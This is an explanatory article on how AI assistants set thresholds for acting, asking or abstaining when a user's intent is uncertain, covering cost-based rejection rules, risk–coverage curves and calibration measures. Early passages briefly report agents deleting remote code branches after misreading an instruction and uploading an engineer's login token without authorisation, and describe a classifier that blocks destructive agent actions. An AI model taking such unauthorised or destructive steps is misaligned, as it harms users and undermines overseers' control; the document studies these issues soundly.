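# Abstention thresholds for inferred user intent and the calibration they require

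## Acting, asking or holding back on a guess about what the user intends

People rarely spell out everything they want from an AI assistant, so the assistant has to estimate the rest. When the estimate is weak, the assistant can ask, wait or decline instead of acting on it. An abstention threshold is the estimated probability at which it switches from one response to another. The idea comes from research on classifiers with a reject option, a branch of machine learning that began around 1970. These programs sort cases into categories but may return no answer where they would probably be wrong. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) lists medical diagnosis and engineering among the fields where a wrong answer can do serious damage. An assistant applies the same idea to estimates of what a person wants, rather than the state of a patient or a machine.

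A user types "cancel my three o'clock" to an assistant that can edit the calendar, but a supplier call and a dentist's appointment both start at three that day, and the assistant can't tell which one the user means. Another user writes, "I'm locked out of this phone, how do I get in?" Here the assistant can tell what the user wants but not whose phone it is.

The calendar request leaves the user's *goal* unclear, meaning what the user wants the assistant to do. The phone request leaves the *purpose* unclear, meaning what the user intends to use the help for, harmless or harmful. The assistant may also be unsure of its *authorisation*, meaning what the user has permitted it to do in pursuit of the goal. For example, an assistant that works out that the supplier call is the one to cancel may still not know whether it may email an apology to everyone on the invitation, or delete the whole weekly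 series. If the locked phone is plugged into a computer that the assistant controls, the only working recovery tool may erase the photos while unlocking it, and a user who wants to get in may not have agreed to that. Authorisation here covers only what the user has allowed the assistant to do; whether the phone's owner has given the user permission is part of the purpose. *Intent* covers goal, authorisation and purpose.

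Developers make similar distinctions in different terms. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its guidelines for model behaviour, tells an assistant facing an unclear goal to make a safe guess if it can, state its assumptions and ask for clarification where that helps. For authorisation, it requires a "scope of autonomy" that both assistant and user understand, covering which sub-goals the assistant may pursue, what it may spend or touch, and when it must stop for approval. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London, and the assistant confirms the dates, hotel area and $4,000 limit before booking anything. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* compare this to a consultant working under a client's scope of work.

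Mistakes about a user's goal can overlap with mistakes about what the user has authorised. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, keeps an internal log of misbehaviour by its agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools). In one entry, an agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches of a code repository. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, which looks more like an unauthorised step than a misunderstanding of the task.

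The distinction matters most after a wrong guess. If the assistant cancels the dentist instead of the supplier, the user will usually notice and say so. A thief asking about the phone has good reason to claim he owns it, as the real owner would, and nobody tells the assistant afterwards that the phone was stolen. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the company's account of the character and conduct it wants from Claude, says that Claude typically cannot verify what users say about themselves or their intentions. It says such claims can still matter, because an unverified reason can make an innocent reading more or less likely, and because a person who lies to get help takes on part of the responsibility. When the question is authorisation, the user can easily answer it and seldom has a motive to lie. But if the assistant does not ask, the user may discover the overstep only after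 the files are gone.

### From a score to a decision

A classifier uses what it can observe about a case to produce a score, here a number between 0 and 1 that represents the probability of some label. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz described an early assistant that worked this way, a Microsoft research program of the late 1990s called LookOut. When the user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to see the calendar or schedule something. Its developers had trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. At a low probability LookOut did nothing, in a middle range it asked the user, and at a high probability it opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to correct.

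Choosing between acting, asking and holding back requires two thresholds. If they are 0.3 and 0.8, for example, the system asks when the score is 0.6. The right thresholds depend on how bad each mistake would be, and LookOut let users specify either that or the thresholds themselves. LookOut also kept learning during use. If the user opened the calendar soon after reading a message, it stored that message as an example of the scheduling goal, but the locked phone offers no comparable signal.

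A *gate* is a rule that lets an assistant proceed, ask or hold back based on an estimate of the user's intent. *Abstention* means not proceeding as asked, and includes waiting, asking, refusing, giving limited help and handing the case over. For example, when LookOut could not identify a day, it gave limited help by showing the whole week. *Deferral* means handing a decision to the user, a human reviewer or another model, and *fallback* is the kind of deferral in which a less capable model answers a flagged request. Some gates rely on a *guard model*, a separate model that labels requests or responses as safe or unsafe.

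Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a classifier that checks each of the programming assistant's actions before the assistant takes it and blocks those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. After a block, the assistant usually finds a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it returns to manual approvals.

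A gate that restricts makes a *false positive* when it holds back a legitimate request or authorised action, as with the widow who cannot reach her husband's photographs. It makes a *false negative* when it lets through a harmful request or unauthorised action, as with the thief who gets his instructions. Anthropic counts both errors and holds that an unhelpful answer is never automatically the safe one. Asking also has a drawback, since constant requests to confirm trivial steps could, as OpenAI warns, teach users to approve everything by habit.

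How often each mistake occurs depends on the classifier and on the *base rate*, which is how common an intent is among the users or requests that the gate handles. Anthropic suggests imagining that 1,000 different people have sent the same message and choosing the reply as a policy for all of them. Suppose 1,000 people ask how to get into a locked phone, and 10 of them are holding a stolen one. A classifier that flags 90% of the thieves and 10% of everyone else will flag 9 thieves and 99 honest people, so one flag in twelve is correct. If 100 of the 1,000 were thieves, the same classifier would flag 90 thieves and 90 honest people, and half of its flags would be correct.

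Whether Claude should help with a request depends on the possible harm and benefit as well as on how many askers have bad intentions. Anthropic wants Claude to decline some tasks even if only one asker in a million could use them to harm others. It wants Claude to carry out other tasks even if most askers mean harm, because the possible harm is slight or the benefit to the rest is large.

### Ten requests worked by hand

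A threshold of 0.8 corresponds to an 80% chance of being correct only if the scores are *calibrated*, meaning that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) gives the example of ten predictions, each made with a confidence of 0.7. The model is calibrated at that level if seven are correct, but not if only four are.

*Coverage* is the share of cases on which the gate does not abstain. *Selective risk* is the error rate, or the average loss, on those cases. The table below applies both measures to ten invented calendar requests. For each request, the classifier picks the meeting that the user most probably means and scores its pick. The assistant cancels the meeting if the score reaches the threshold and otherwise asks the user.

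| Case | Score | Pick correct? | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | yes | acts | acts | acts |
| 2 | 0.94 | yes | acts | acts | acts |
| 3 | 0.91 | yes | acts | acts | acts |
| 4 | 0.86 | yes | acts | acts | acts |
| 5 | 0.82 | no | acts | acts | asks |
| 6 | 0.77 | yes | acts | acts | asks |
| 7 | 0.72 | yes | acts | acts | asks |
| 8 | 0.64 | no | acts | asks | asks |
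| 9 | 0.58 | yes | acts | asks | asks |
| 10 | 0.53 | no | acts | asks | asks |
| Coverage | | | 10/10 = 100% | 7/10 = 70% | 4/10 = 40% |
| Selective risk | | | 3/10 = 30% | 1/7 = 14% | 0/4 = 0% |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.85 prevents every wrong cancellation but requires six questions. Three of them were unnecessary, because the assistant had already picked the right meeting. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes this kind of classifier by its full curve of risk against coverage, since a single threshold gives only one point on the curve. Risk can rise as the threshold rises. At a threshold of 0.8, the assistant would act on five cases and get one wrong, a selective risk of 20%. This is worse than at 0.7, because the higher threshold excludes two correct picks but still includes the wrong one at 0.82.

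The same ten cases yield a figure for calibration. The usual measure is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE, the average gap between confidence and accuracy over bins of confidence. With $n$ cases sorted into bins $B_m$ by score,

$$ECE = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,acc(B_m) - conf(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

where $acc$ is the share of correct picks in a bin and $conf$ the average score there. Bins 0.2 wide put cases 1 to 5 together, with an average score of 0.90 and 80% correct. Cases 6 to 8 average 0.71 with 67% correct, and the last two average 0.555 with 50% correct. The classifier is overconfident in each bin, and the weighted sum is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.043 + 0.2 × 0.055, or about 0.07.

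Halving the bin width gives an ECE of 0.21 for the same cases and scores. Using only ten cases exaggerates the effect, but Pavlovic lists sensitivity to binning among the most common complaints about ECE. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) adds that ECE falls as the number of test cases grows, even when the model's calibration stays fixed. ECEs from different experiments are therefore not directly comparable. Because ECE is an average, it can also hide one badly miscalibrated bin, so *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) suggests that risk-averse users look at the largest gap in any bin.

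Calibration also does not ensure that a model can tell cases apart. Pavlovic gives the example of a model that labels every picture a cat with a confidence of 0.7, in a collection where 70% of the pictures are cats. Its ECE is zero. Likewise, a classifier that assigned each of the 1,000 phone owners and thieves a 0.01 probability of harmful purpose would be perfectly calibrated but could not distinguish the thieves from the owners.

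### What the theory takes for granted

Low confidence scores have different causes. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguity, where the available information does not determine the answer or the model cannot capture the pattern, from novelty, where a case is unlike anything in the training data. "Cancel my three o'clock" is ambiguous if neither the message nor the calendar indicates which meeting the user means. More training would not resolve this, but asking the user would. Agents do not reliably ask. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents refrain from acting when they should, cites earlier work in which agents tended to invent a missing detail instead.

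The mathematics of when to abstain is well developed, and much of it starts from one setting. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) derives the best rules for this setting, in which a random process produces each input with its label and a stated loss penalises wrong predictions, assuming that the underlying probabilities are known. Applying this to intent assumes a fixed true label, some fact about the user that makes the guess right or wrong, but a user who has forgotten that there are two meetings at three may not have had either in mind. Pavlovic notes that the common calibration measures all assume such labels are available, although people labelling the same picture may disagree with good reason.

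It also assumes stable data. Developers measure coverage and selective risk on a test set, and Hendrickx and colleagues state the usual condition that this set represents the environment where the model will work. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the cases developers used to tune a gate and the cases it receives in use, as when users phrase a familiar request in an unfamiliar dialect.

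Someone then has to decide how bad each outcome would be. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) describes one family of methods that requires a penalty for each kind of error and for each abstention. Another family instead requires a target, either a minimum coverage or a maximum risk. In the calendar case, the user could at least say how bad a wrong cancellation is compared with a needless question. In the phone case, much of the harm from a mistake falls on a stranger outside the conversation.

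Methods for deferral also usually assume that the expert, though possibly slow or mistaken, has no reason to deceive. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) presents learning to defer as a generalisation of the reject option. The system passes hard cases to a human expert instead of only incurring a penalty for abstaining. In the calendar example, the best expert is the user, who knows which meeting it was. The user is also the best expert in the phone example, but there the user's honesty is in doubt.

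## Theory: setting the threshold from the costs of each mistake

How sure an assistant should be before it acts depends on what each mistake would cost. In 1970 Chow worked out the relation for pattern-recognition systems that may decline to answer. Suppose that a correct answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1 and an abstention costs $c$. If the most probable answer has a probability $q$ of being right, answering costs $1-q$ on average, while abstaining always costs $c$. Answering is cheaper when $1-q<c$, so the system should answer only if

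$$q > 1-c$$

Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, write Chow's rule for yes-or-no questions as two thresholds on the probability of "yes". The system answers "yes" above $1-c$ and "no" below $c$, and abstains in between. With $c=0.2$, it abstains between 0.2 and 0.8. They take $c$ to be less than 0.5, as most studies do. With a higher $c$, the system would never abstain, since the likelier answer is wrong at most half the time.

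The threshold depends only on the ratio of the loss from asking a question to the loss from a wrong action, whether both are measured in minutes or money. If a wrong cancellation takes ten minutes to fix and a question takes one minute to answer, $c$ is 0.1, and the assistant should cancel only when it is more than 90% sure which meeting the user means. If the user is driving and a question is as bad as losing three minutes, $c$ rises to 0.3 and the threshold falls to 0.7.

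### Four outcomes

Chow's rule gives abstention the same penalty whichever answer is correct. This roughly fits a request like "cancel my three o'clock", where a clarifying question only delays what the user asked for, but it fits badly when an assistant offers help unasked. If LookOut, the scheduling program, left the calendar closed, a user who wanted it had to open it by hand, but a user who was just reading email lost nothing.

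Horvitz therefore started from four outcomes in his 1999 paper. The user either has the goal ($G$) or does not ($\neg G$), and the system either acts ($A$) or does not ($\neg A$). Each outcome has a utility $u$, a number for how good it is for the user. If $p$ is the estimated probability that the user has the goal, the expected utilities of acting and not acting are

$$eu(A) = p\,u(A,G) + (1-p)\,u(A,\neg G)$$

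$$eu(\neg A) = p\,u(\neg A,G) + (1-p)\,u(\neg A,\neg G)$$

Setting these equal and solving for $p$ gives the threshold:

$$p^* = \frac{u(\neg A,\neg G)-u(A,\neg G)}{[u(\neg A,\neg G)-u(A,\neg G)]+[u(A,G)-u(\neg A,G)]}$$

The numerator is the loss from an unwanted action and the last bracket is the gain from a wanted one, each compared with doing nothing. The system should act when $p$ is above $p^*$. If the loss is nine times the gain, the threshold is 0.9. Chow's rule is the special case where a correct answer has utility 0, a wrong one has −1 and abstaining has $-c$, which gives a threshold of $1-c$.

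Suppose that opening the calendar is worth 1 to a user who wants it and 0 to one who does not, while doing nothing is worth 0.3 to the first user and 0.9 to the second. An unwanted action then loses 0.9 and a wanted one gains 0.7, so the threshold is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.7), or about 0.56.

The utilities change with the situation. Horvitz pointed out that an unwanted window is worse for a user deep in another task, which raises the threshold, and less bad on a large screen, which lowers it. A user in a hurry loses more when the system does not help. If being in a hurry reduces $u(\neg A,G)$ from 0.3 to 0, the threshold falls from 0.56 to 0.47.

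### Asking as a third option

A question ($D$, for dialogue) is usually worth less than doing the right thing at once and more than doing the wrong thing. Let it be worth 0.85 if the user wants the calendar, who then gets it after a short delay, and 0.75 if not, since the user has answered a question for nothing. Each option's expected utility is now a straight line in $p$:

- acting: $p$
- waiting: $0.9-0.6p$
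- asking: $0.75+0.1p$

The best choice is the one with the highest line. The lines for waiting and asking cross at 0.15/0.7, or about 0.21, and those for asking and acting cross at 0.75/0.9, or about 0.83. The system should therefore wait below 0.21, ask between 0.21 and 0.83, and act above 0.83. The next table shows how these thresholds move when one part of the example changes.

| Change to the example | Wait below | Ask between | Act above |
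|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 0.21 and 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Action easy to undo: $u(A,\neg G)=0.6$ | 0.21 | 0.21 and 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Action irreversible: $u(A,\neg G)=-5$ | 0.21 | 0.21 and 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Both asking utilities lower by 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.36 and 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Both asking utilities lower by about 0.24 | 0.56 | never | 0.56 |

Making the action irreversible moves only the upper threshold, because the lower one compares waiting with asking. Increasing the loss from asking moves both. In some cases where it would have asked, the system now stays quiet, and in others, such as at a probability of 0.75, it now acts. When asking loses about 0.24, the two thresholds meet at 0.56, the threshold from the example without questions, and asking is no longer worthwhile. For the irreversible action, asking stops being worthwhile when it loses about 0.48.

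LookOut used two such thresholds. Its probabilities came from a linear support vector machine, a classifier that learned a weight for each feature of a message's text and drew a boundary between messages that called for the calendar and those that did not. If a user replaced the default utilities, LookOut recalculated the thresholds.

Horvitz noted that a threshold set by hand still implies utilities. A user who lets LookOut act only above a probability of 0.9 implicitly judges that, relative to being asked a question, an unwanted appointment window loses nine times as much as a wanted one gains. LookOut was also designed to make its questions less of a nuisance. It waited before offering help so that users had time to read, and waited longer when the message was long. If the user ignored a question, it apologised and disappeared.

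A recent rule for voice assistants has the same structure. Latif, Sandu and colleagues (2026), in *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers*, let a correct action gain $G$, a wrong one cost $C$ and a question cost the user an effort $\kappa$. If the answer always settles the matter, asking is worth $G-\kappa$, and the assistant should act only if

$$p \ge 1-\frac{\kappa}{G+C}$$

This is Chow's rule with $c=\kappa/(G+C)$. For $G=1$ and $\kappa=0.3$, a reversible action with $C=1$ needs a probability of 0.85, and an irreversible one with $C=10$ needs 0.97. The same evidence can therefore be enough to read out the weather but not to place an order. In tests on recorded audio, Latif and colleagues got five times as many costly errors when they removed the action's risk from the gate's inputs.

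### When nobody can state the costs

To use these rules, someone has to put numbers on the outcomes, and often nobody can. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* gives the example of a self-driving system that can hand control back to the driver. It is hard to quantify how bad handing back control is compared with misreading the road.

A developer can set a target for risk or for coverage instead of deciding how bad it is to abstain. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* calls these the bounded-improvement and bounded-abstention models, and credits both to a 2005 paper by Pietraszek. *MOBA* (2019) notes that a developer using bounded abstention still has to know how bad each kind of wrong answer is.

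| Formulation | What the developer states | What the rule optimises |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-based (Chow) | Cost of abstaining | Lowest total expected cost |
| Bounded improvement | Highest acceptable risk | Most coverage |
| Bounded abstention | Lowest acceptable coverage | Least risk |

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* proves that all three formulations lead to the same kind of rule, which makes the best guess, estimates its expected loss, and abstains if that loss is above a threshold. If a rule accepted a risky case and rejected a safer one, swapping them would reduce the risk without changing the coverage. An optimal rule therefore accepts the safest cases first, and the three formulations differ only in where they stop. If several cases tie at the stopping point, the rule may have to accept some of them at random to meet its target exactly.

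For example, in the ten calendar requests in the earlier table, the assistant picked the wrong meeting three times, with scores of 0.82, 0.64 and 0.53. If the developer allows a risk of at most 15%, the assistant can act on the seven highest-scoring requests, with one error. If the developer instead requires at least 70% coverage, acting on the same seven gives the lowest risk. With an abstention cost of 0.4, acting on those seven results in one error and three questions, for a total cost of 2.2, and no other cut-off has a lower total cost.

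However, applying Chow's rule directly to the scores would set the threshold at 0.6 and accept the wrong pick scored at 0.64, raising the total to 2.8. The classifier is overconfident, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors.

A limit on average risk also protects individual users less than it may seem to, because safer requests bring the average down. With the 15% limit, the lowest-scoring request the assistant acts on has a score of 0.72, so the classifier estimates a 28% chance that it is wrong.

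The formulations also respond differently when the mix of users changes. With accurate probabilities, Chow's threshold depends only on the costs, so it stays the same if thieves become rarer among the people asking about locked phones. Thresholds for a fixed risk or coverage depend on the whole population of cases. For example, a rule that holds back the riskiest 5% of phone requests still holds back 5% in a week when no thief writes in.

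### Drawing and reading a risk–coverage curve

To draw a risk–coverage curve, a developer sorts test cases from highest score to lowest, then works down the list and plots the selective risk so far against the coverage after each case. For the ten calendar requests, the risk is zero up to 40% coverage, rises to 20% at 50%, falls to 14% at 70% and ends at 30% when the assistant acts on all ten.

At full coverage, the curve shows how often the classifier is wrong if it never abstains. The rest of the curve shows how well its scores separate right picks from wrong ones. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* summarises the curve by averaging the risk over all its points. For the ten requests, this average is 0.128. With the same picks, it would have been 0.065 if the scores had ranked all three wrong ones last. The scores affect the curve only through their order, so halving every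 score would leave the curve unchanged but ruin the calibration.

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, asked which combinations of risk and coverage are possible. They studied the case where the input fully determines the label and one of the candidate rules is perfect. A system can then guarantee zero errors by answering only where every candidate rule that fits the training data agrees. If the number of candidate rules is finite, the system can still cover nearly all cases with enough training examples, but if it is infinite, the system may have to abstain on everything.

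The assumption that the input determines the label fails for many guesses about intent. An owner and a thief can type the same sentence about a locked phone, and two users with identical calendars can send the same request but mean different meetings. A gate that uses only the message and the calendar cannot guarantee zero errors on such requests unless it abstains on all of them.

Guaranteeing low risk requires less. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* describes a procedure that searches for a threshold on a labelled sample and calculates an upper limit on the true risk at each threshold it tries. The experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, and a network that classified 93.5% of them correctly. With a target of at most 1% error, guaranteed with 99.9% probability, the system answered 79% of about 5,000 new pictures and got 0.9% of those wrong.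 With a 2% target, it answered 85% and got 1.5% of those wrong.

The procedure needs labelled cases from the same source as the new ones, so it would have few to use for the phone requests, where the user's purpose rarely becomes known.

### Pricing different kinds of abstention

An assistant inferring intent can still compare the expected results of its options and choose the best, as in Chow's rule, but a single abstention cost does not suit every case. One solution is to let the cost vary. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) gives a version of the rule with a cost $c(x)$ for each input $x$ and a threshold of $1-c(x)$. An assistant could then use a threshold of 0.9 when the user is free and 0.7 when the user is in a meeting.

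This still assigns the same cost to every kind of abstention. *Vision* (2026) adds two options to asking and waiting: suggesting an action without carrying it out, and choosing a reversible alternative. For example, a home assistant might adjust the lights by itself in a familiar situation and only suggest the change in a new one. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) extends Horvitz's comparison to agents built on language models and assigns separate costs to interruptions, questions, wrong actions and losses of privacy.

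In Horvitz's framework, each extra option adds another expected-utility line to the comparison. Suppose LookOut can also show the whole week without creating an appointment, and that this is worth 0.9 to a user who wants to schedule something and 0.6 to one who does not. With the original figures for the other options, the system should ask when the probability that the user wants to schedule something is between 0.21 and 0.75, show the week between 0.75 and 0.86, and create the appointment above 0.86. The system never uses an option whose line is nowhere the highest.

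Latif and colleagues suggest that a voice assistant should keep listening as long as the expected benefit of hearing more outweighs the harm of the delay, which grows with time. This matters when users correct themselves, as in "fifty, sorry, fifteen". In their simulation, waiting before risky actions reduced how often the assistant acted on the uncorrected words from 38.6% of cases to 2.4%, and added 0.44 seconds.

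A refusal can do far more harm than a delay. The owner of the locked phone, for example, may lose photographs that exist nowhere else. A gate that assigns every abstention the same small loss as a short question would therefore refuse too often.

### What a question is worth

The value of a question depends on the answer. If a question settles the matter only 80% of the time and the assistant otherwise does nothing, with no further loss, the formula of Latif and colleagues lowers the threshold from 0.85 to 0.75 for the reversible action, but only from 0.97 to 0.95 for the irreversible one. The formula covers users who answer vaguely or walk away, but not users who lie. If an owner and a thief would both reply "it's mine", the reply doesn't change the probability.

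Sometimes the user's answer to a clarifying question would not change what the assistant does. If two calendar entries at three o'clock are duplicates of one meeting that the user wants to cancel, the assistant can be only 50% sure which entry the user means and still have no reason to ask. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) criticises fixed thresholds on uncertainty for this reason. The paper's system, REVOIR, lists several things the user might mean, simulates the user's answer under each, and estimates how much the answer would improve its final action. It asks only if the estimated improvement exceeds the cost of asking.

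On ambiguous factual questions, two methods came close to REVOIR in correctness. One asked clarifying questions until its uncertainty fell below a tuned threshold, and the other chose questions for the information they would yield. With GPT-5.4-mini, these methods asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR.

The chance to correct a mistake also matters. In a version of the test that used a smaller model and let users correct wrong answers, only REVOIR needed fewer questions and corrections in total than before. This matches the table above, where making an action easy to undo lowered the threshold for acting from 0.83 to 0.50. Language models played the users in these tests and answered according to an assigned goal, so the results apply to cooperative users with an unclear goal, not to people hiding a purpose.

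*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that can also search for the answer itself before using up a person's limited attention. The best policy is to ask once the number of failed searches reaches a threshold, and a high enough cost of asking pushes this threshold above any given number.

### Costs that fall on other people

Horvitz defined the utilities by what is good for the user. LookOut could let users choose the thresholds because they were the ones its mistakes affected. If users could choose the threshold for phone requests, a thief could set it to zero so that the system never abstained.

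Questions can also bother people other than the user. Latif and colleagues calculate that a voice assistant should ask rather than stay silent only if the probability that someone is talking to it exceeds a threshold. They advise designers to set this threshold higher than the consequences for the user alone would suggest, because questioning a bystander is socially awkward.

When a request may have a harmful purpose, the potential harm to others can determine whether to hold it back. In the earlier example, 1,000 people ask about a locked phone, 10 of them are thieves, and the classifier flags 9 thieves and 99 honest people. Suppose that help gives an honest person 1 unit of benefit, and that helping a thief does 20 units of harm to the phone's owner. Holding back all the flagged requests forgoes 99 units of benefit and prevents 180 units of harm, so the gate should hold them back even though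 11 out of 12 come from honest people. If helping a thief does only 10 units of harm, holding them back prevents only 90 units of harm, less than the 99 units of benefit forgone, so the gate should ignore the flag.

The formula sets the threshold on the probability of a harmless purpose at 0.95 if a stolen phone is 20 times as bad as an owner's lost access, and at 0.91 if it is 10 times as bad. The probability for a flagged request is 0.92, so the gate's decision depends on which ratio is used, and neither the classifier nor the user can supply that ratio.

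Anthropic's view is that Claude should decline some tasks even if only one asker in a million means harm. By a similar comparison of costs, declining is justified only if the harm that one person could do outweighs the combined benefit to the other 999,999.

### Permission and the limits of trading costs

The probability in these formulas must cover everything that has to be true for the action to be right. Latif and colleagues list three conditions for a voice assistant: the speech was meant for the assistant, the speaker may give the order, and the assistant heard the words correctly. If each has a probability of 0.95 and they are independent, the probability that all three hold is only 0.86, below the 0.97 that the irreversible action requires. Similarly, an assistant that is 95% sure of the goal and 95% sure of its authorisation may be only about 90% sure that it should act.

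Multiplying probabilities still allows a large enough benefit to outweigh doubtful permission. Suppose the assistant thinks it 90% likely that the user would accept losing the photos on the locked phone, and puts a very high value on getting the user back in. The formula could then favour running the recovery tool that erases them. *Proactive Service Agents* argues that authorisation cannot be treated as a cost that enough benefit offsets. In its framework, an agent may ask for permission but may not take an outside action while authorisation for that action is unknown. The framework also limits the probability of a severe loss, separately from the average outcome.

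Treating permission this way protects users whose consent the assistant would otherwise guess. It also makes the assistant ask more questions, because users rarely spell out permission for every small step. The assistant still needs a confidence level at which it treats permission as known, and the four utilities do not determine that level.

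## Theory: how accurate the probabilities must be for the threshold to work

Chow's rule assumes the probabilities are correct, but a threshold can work well even when they are quite wrong. Suppose the assistant should cancel a meeting only if the probability that the user wants it cancelled is above 0.9. If the assistant estimates 0.97, the true probability could be 0.99 or 0.92, and cancelling would be right either way. The error leads to a wrong decision only when the estimate and the true probability are on opposite sides of 0.9.

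Chow's rule depends only on which label is most probable and whether its probability exceeds $1-c$. Charoenphakdee and colleagues built a training method on this fact. It trains one classifier per label to decide whether that label's probability exceeds $1-c$, without estimating the probability itself. Because the training depends on the abstention penalty $c$, a classifier trained for a user at a desk would not suit the same user while driving, when being asked a question is worse.

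Another approach keeps the scores and moves the threshold. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) recommends this for naive Bayes classifiers, which usually rank cases correctly but tend to give probabilities far too close to 0 or 1. The developer finds by experiment which raw score corresponds to the desired probability and uses that score as the threshold.

Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, worked out how much a wrong score loses. Let $s$ be the score, $k(s)$ the share of cases with that score in which the user really has the goal, and $t$ the threshold that follows from the utilities. Let $U$ be the loss from an unwanted action plus the gain from a wanted one, which is the denominator in Horvitz's formula. The average loss from miscalibration at score $s$, which they call regret, is

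$$R_{cal}(s) = \begin{cases} U\,|k(s)-t| & \text{if } s \text{ and } k(s) \text{ lie on opposite sides of } t\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In the LookOut example without questions, $U$ is 1.6 and $t$ is about 0.56. If users want the calendar in only 50% of the cases scored 0.6, opening it loses 1.6 × 0.0625, or 0.1, per case. If they want it in 70% of the cases scored 0.95, the score is less accurate, but the regret is zero because 70% is still above $t$. The paper also proves that when $k(s)$ never falls as $s$ rises, moving the threshold removes all of this regret, as does recalibrating every score. Both remedies need labelled cases to show where $k(s)$ crosses $t$.

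### What a low average error hides

A low ECE limits regret. Whenever a score leads to the wrong decision, $t$ lies between $s$ and $k(s)$, so $|k(s)-t|$ is at most $|k(s)-s|$. The average regret is therefore at most $U$ times the true ECE. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, prove this for losses scaled so that $U$ is 1.

The ceiling applies to the average, however, and the cases near the threshold may be a small part of it. Suppose 2% of calendar requests score 0.92 but the assistant picks the right meeting in only 60% of them, while every other score is perfectly calibrated. The ECE is 0.02 × 0.32, or about 0.006, which would pass almost any test even though the assistant cancels the wrong meeting in 40% of the requests that score 0.92.

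Developers also cannot observe the true ECE, and in the binned estimate, errors on either side of a threshold can cancel. Suppose half of all requests score 0.88 and are right 94% of the time, and the other half score 0.92 and are right 86% of the time. In a bin from 0.8 to 1.0, the average score and accuracy are both 0.90, so the binned ECE is zero. But a gate with a threshold of 0.9 makes the wrong decision on every request, because it abstains on the first half and acts on the second.

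Smaller bins and more data do not fully solve this. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) restates a result that no method can estimate ECE reliably without assumptions about how smoothly accuracy varies with the score. If ECE is computed with squared gaps and the classifier's scores cover some range around 0.5, any estimator is off by at least 0.125 on average for some population of cases, however large the sample. The paper's alternative sorts the cases by score, multiplies each case's error by its neighbour's, and averages the products. Neighbours have nearly the same score, so errors in a consistent direction produce positive products and random errors cancel.

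Rossellini and colleagues propose a measure better suited to a gate, called cutoff calibration error. For each range of scores, they add up the differences between outcome and score and divide by the total number of cases. The error is the largest result over all ranges. In the example with scores of 0.88 and 0.92, it is 0.03 instead of zero. Developers can estimate it from ordinary samples, and with $U$ scaled to 1, moving the threshold cannot reduce the average loss by more than twice the error.

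Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested how well ECE predicts the benefit of recalibration, using six pretrained models on 14 hate-speech datasets with 11 thresholds between 0.01 and 0.99. Their estimate of regret at the threshold accounted for 88% of the variation in how much recalibration helped, while ECE and three similar measures correlated very poorly with that benefit. Detecting hate speech is more like judging whether a user has a harmful purpose than like interpreting a calendar request, but the formula behind the result applies to both.

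### Calibrated scores that mix unlike cases

Even perfectly calibrated probabilities can still lead to bad decisions. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of a cancer classifier that assigns a probability of 0.6 to a group of people, 60% of whom have cancer. The group could consist of one subgroup in which everyone has cancer and another in which 20% do. The score would then be wrong for every person in the group, even though it is calibrated.

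They estimate the resulting error, the *grouping loss*, for modern image and language models, and find it especially when the data shift. For squared error, the grouping loss at score $s$ is the variance of the true probabilities $Q$ among the cases that share that score:

$$GL(s) = \mathrm{Var}[\,Q \mid s\,]$$

Suppose the assistant scores requests from two equally large groups of users at 0.9. Users with tidy calendars always mean the meeting it picks, and users with overlapping calendars mean it 80% of the time. The average is 90%, so the score is calibrated, and the variance of the true rates is 0.01. With a threshold of 0.9, the assistant should act for the first group and ask the second. Adjusting the score cannot achieve this, because both groups have the same score.

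The 2025 paper by Perez-Lebel and colleagues limits how much regret this can cause. The total regret is the calibration regret plus a grouping regret $R_{group}$, which satisfies

$$U\,\bigl[GL(s)-V(s)\bigr]_+ \;\le\; R_{group}(s) \;\le\; \tfrac{U}{2}\Bigl(\sqrt{GL(s)+(k(s)-t)^2}-|k(s)-t|\Bigr)$$

The brackets with a plus sign mean that a negative value is replaced by zero. $V(s)$ is the largest variance that can occur without causing harm. It equals $(1-k)(k-t)$ when $k$ is above the threshold and $k(t-k)$ when it is below.

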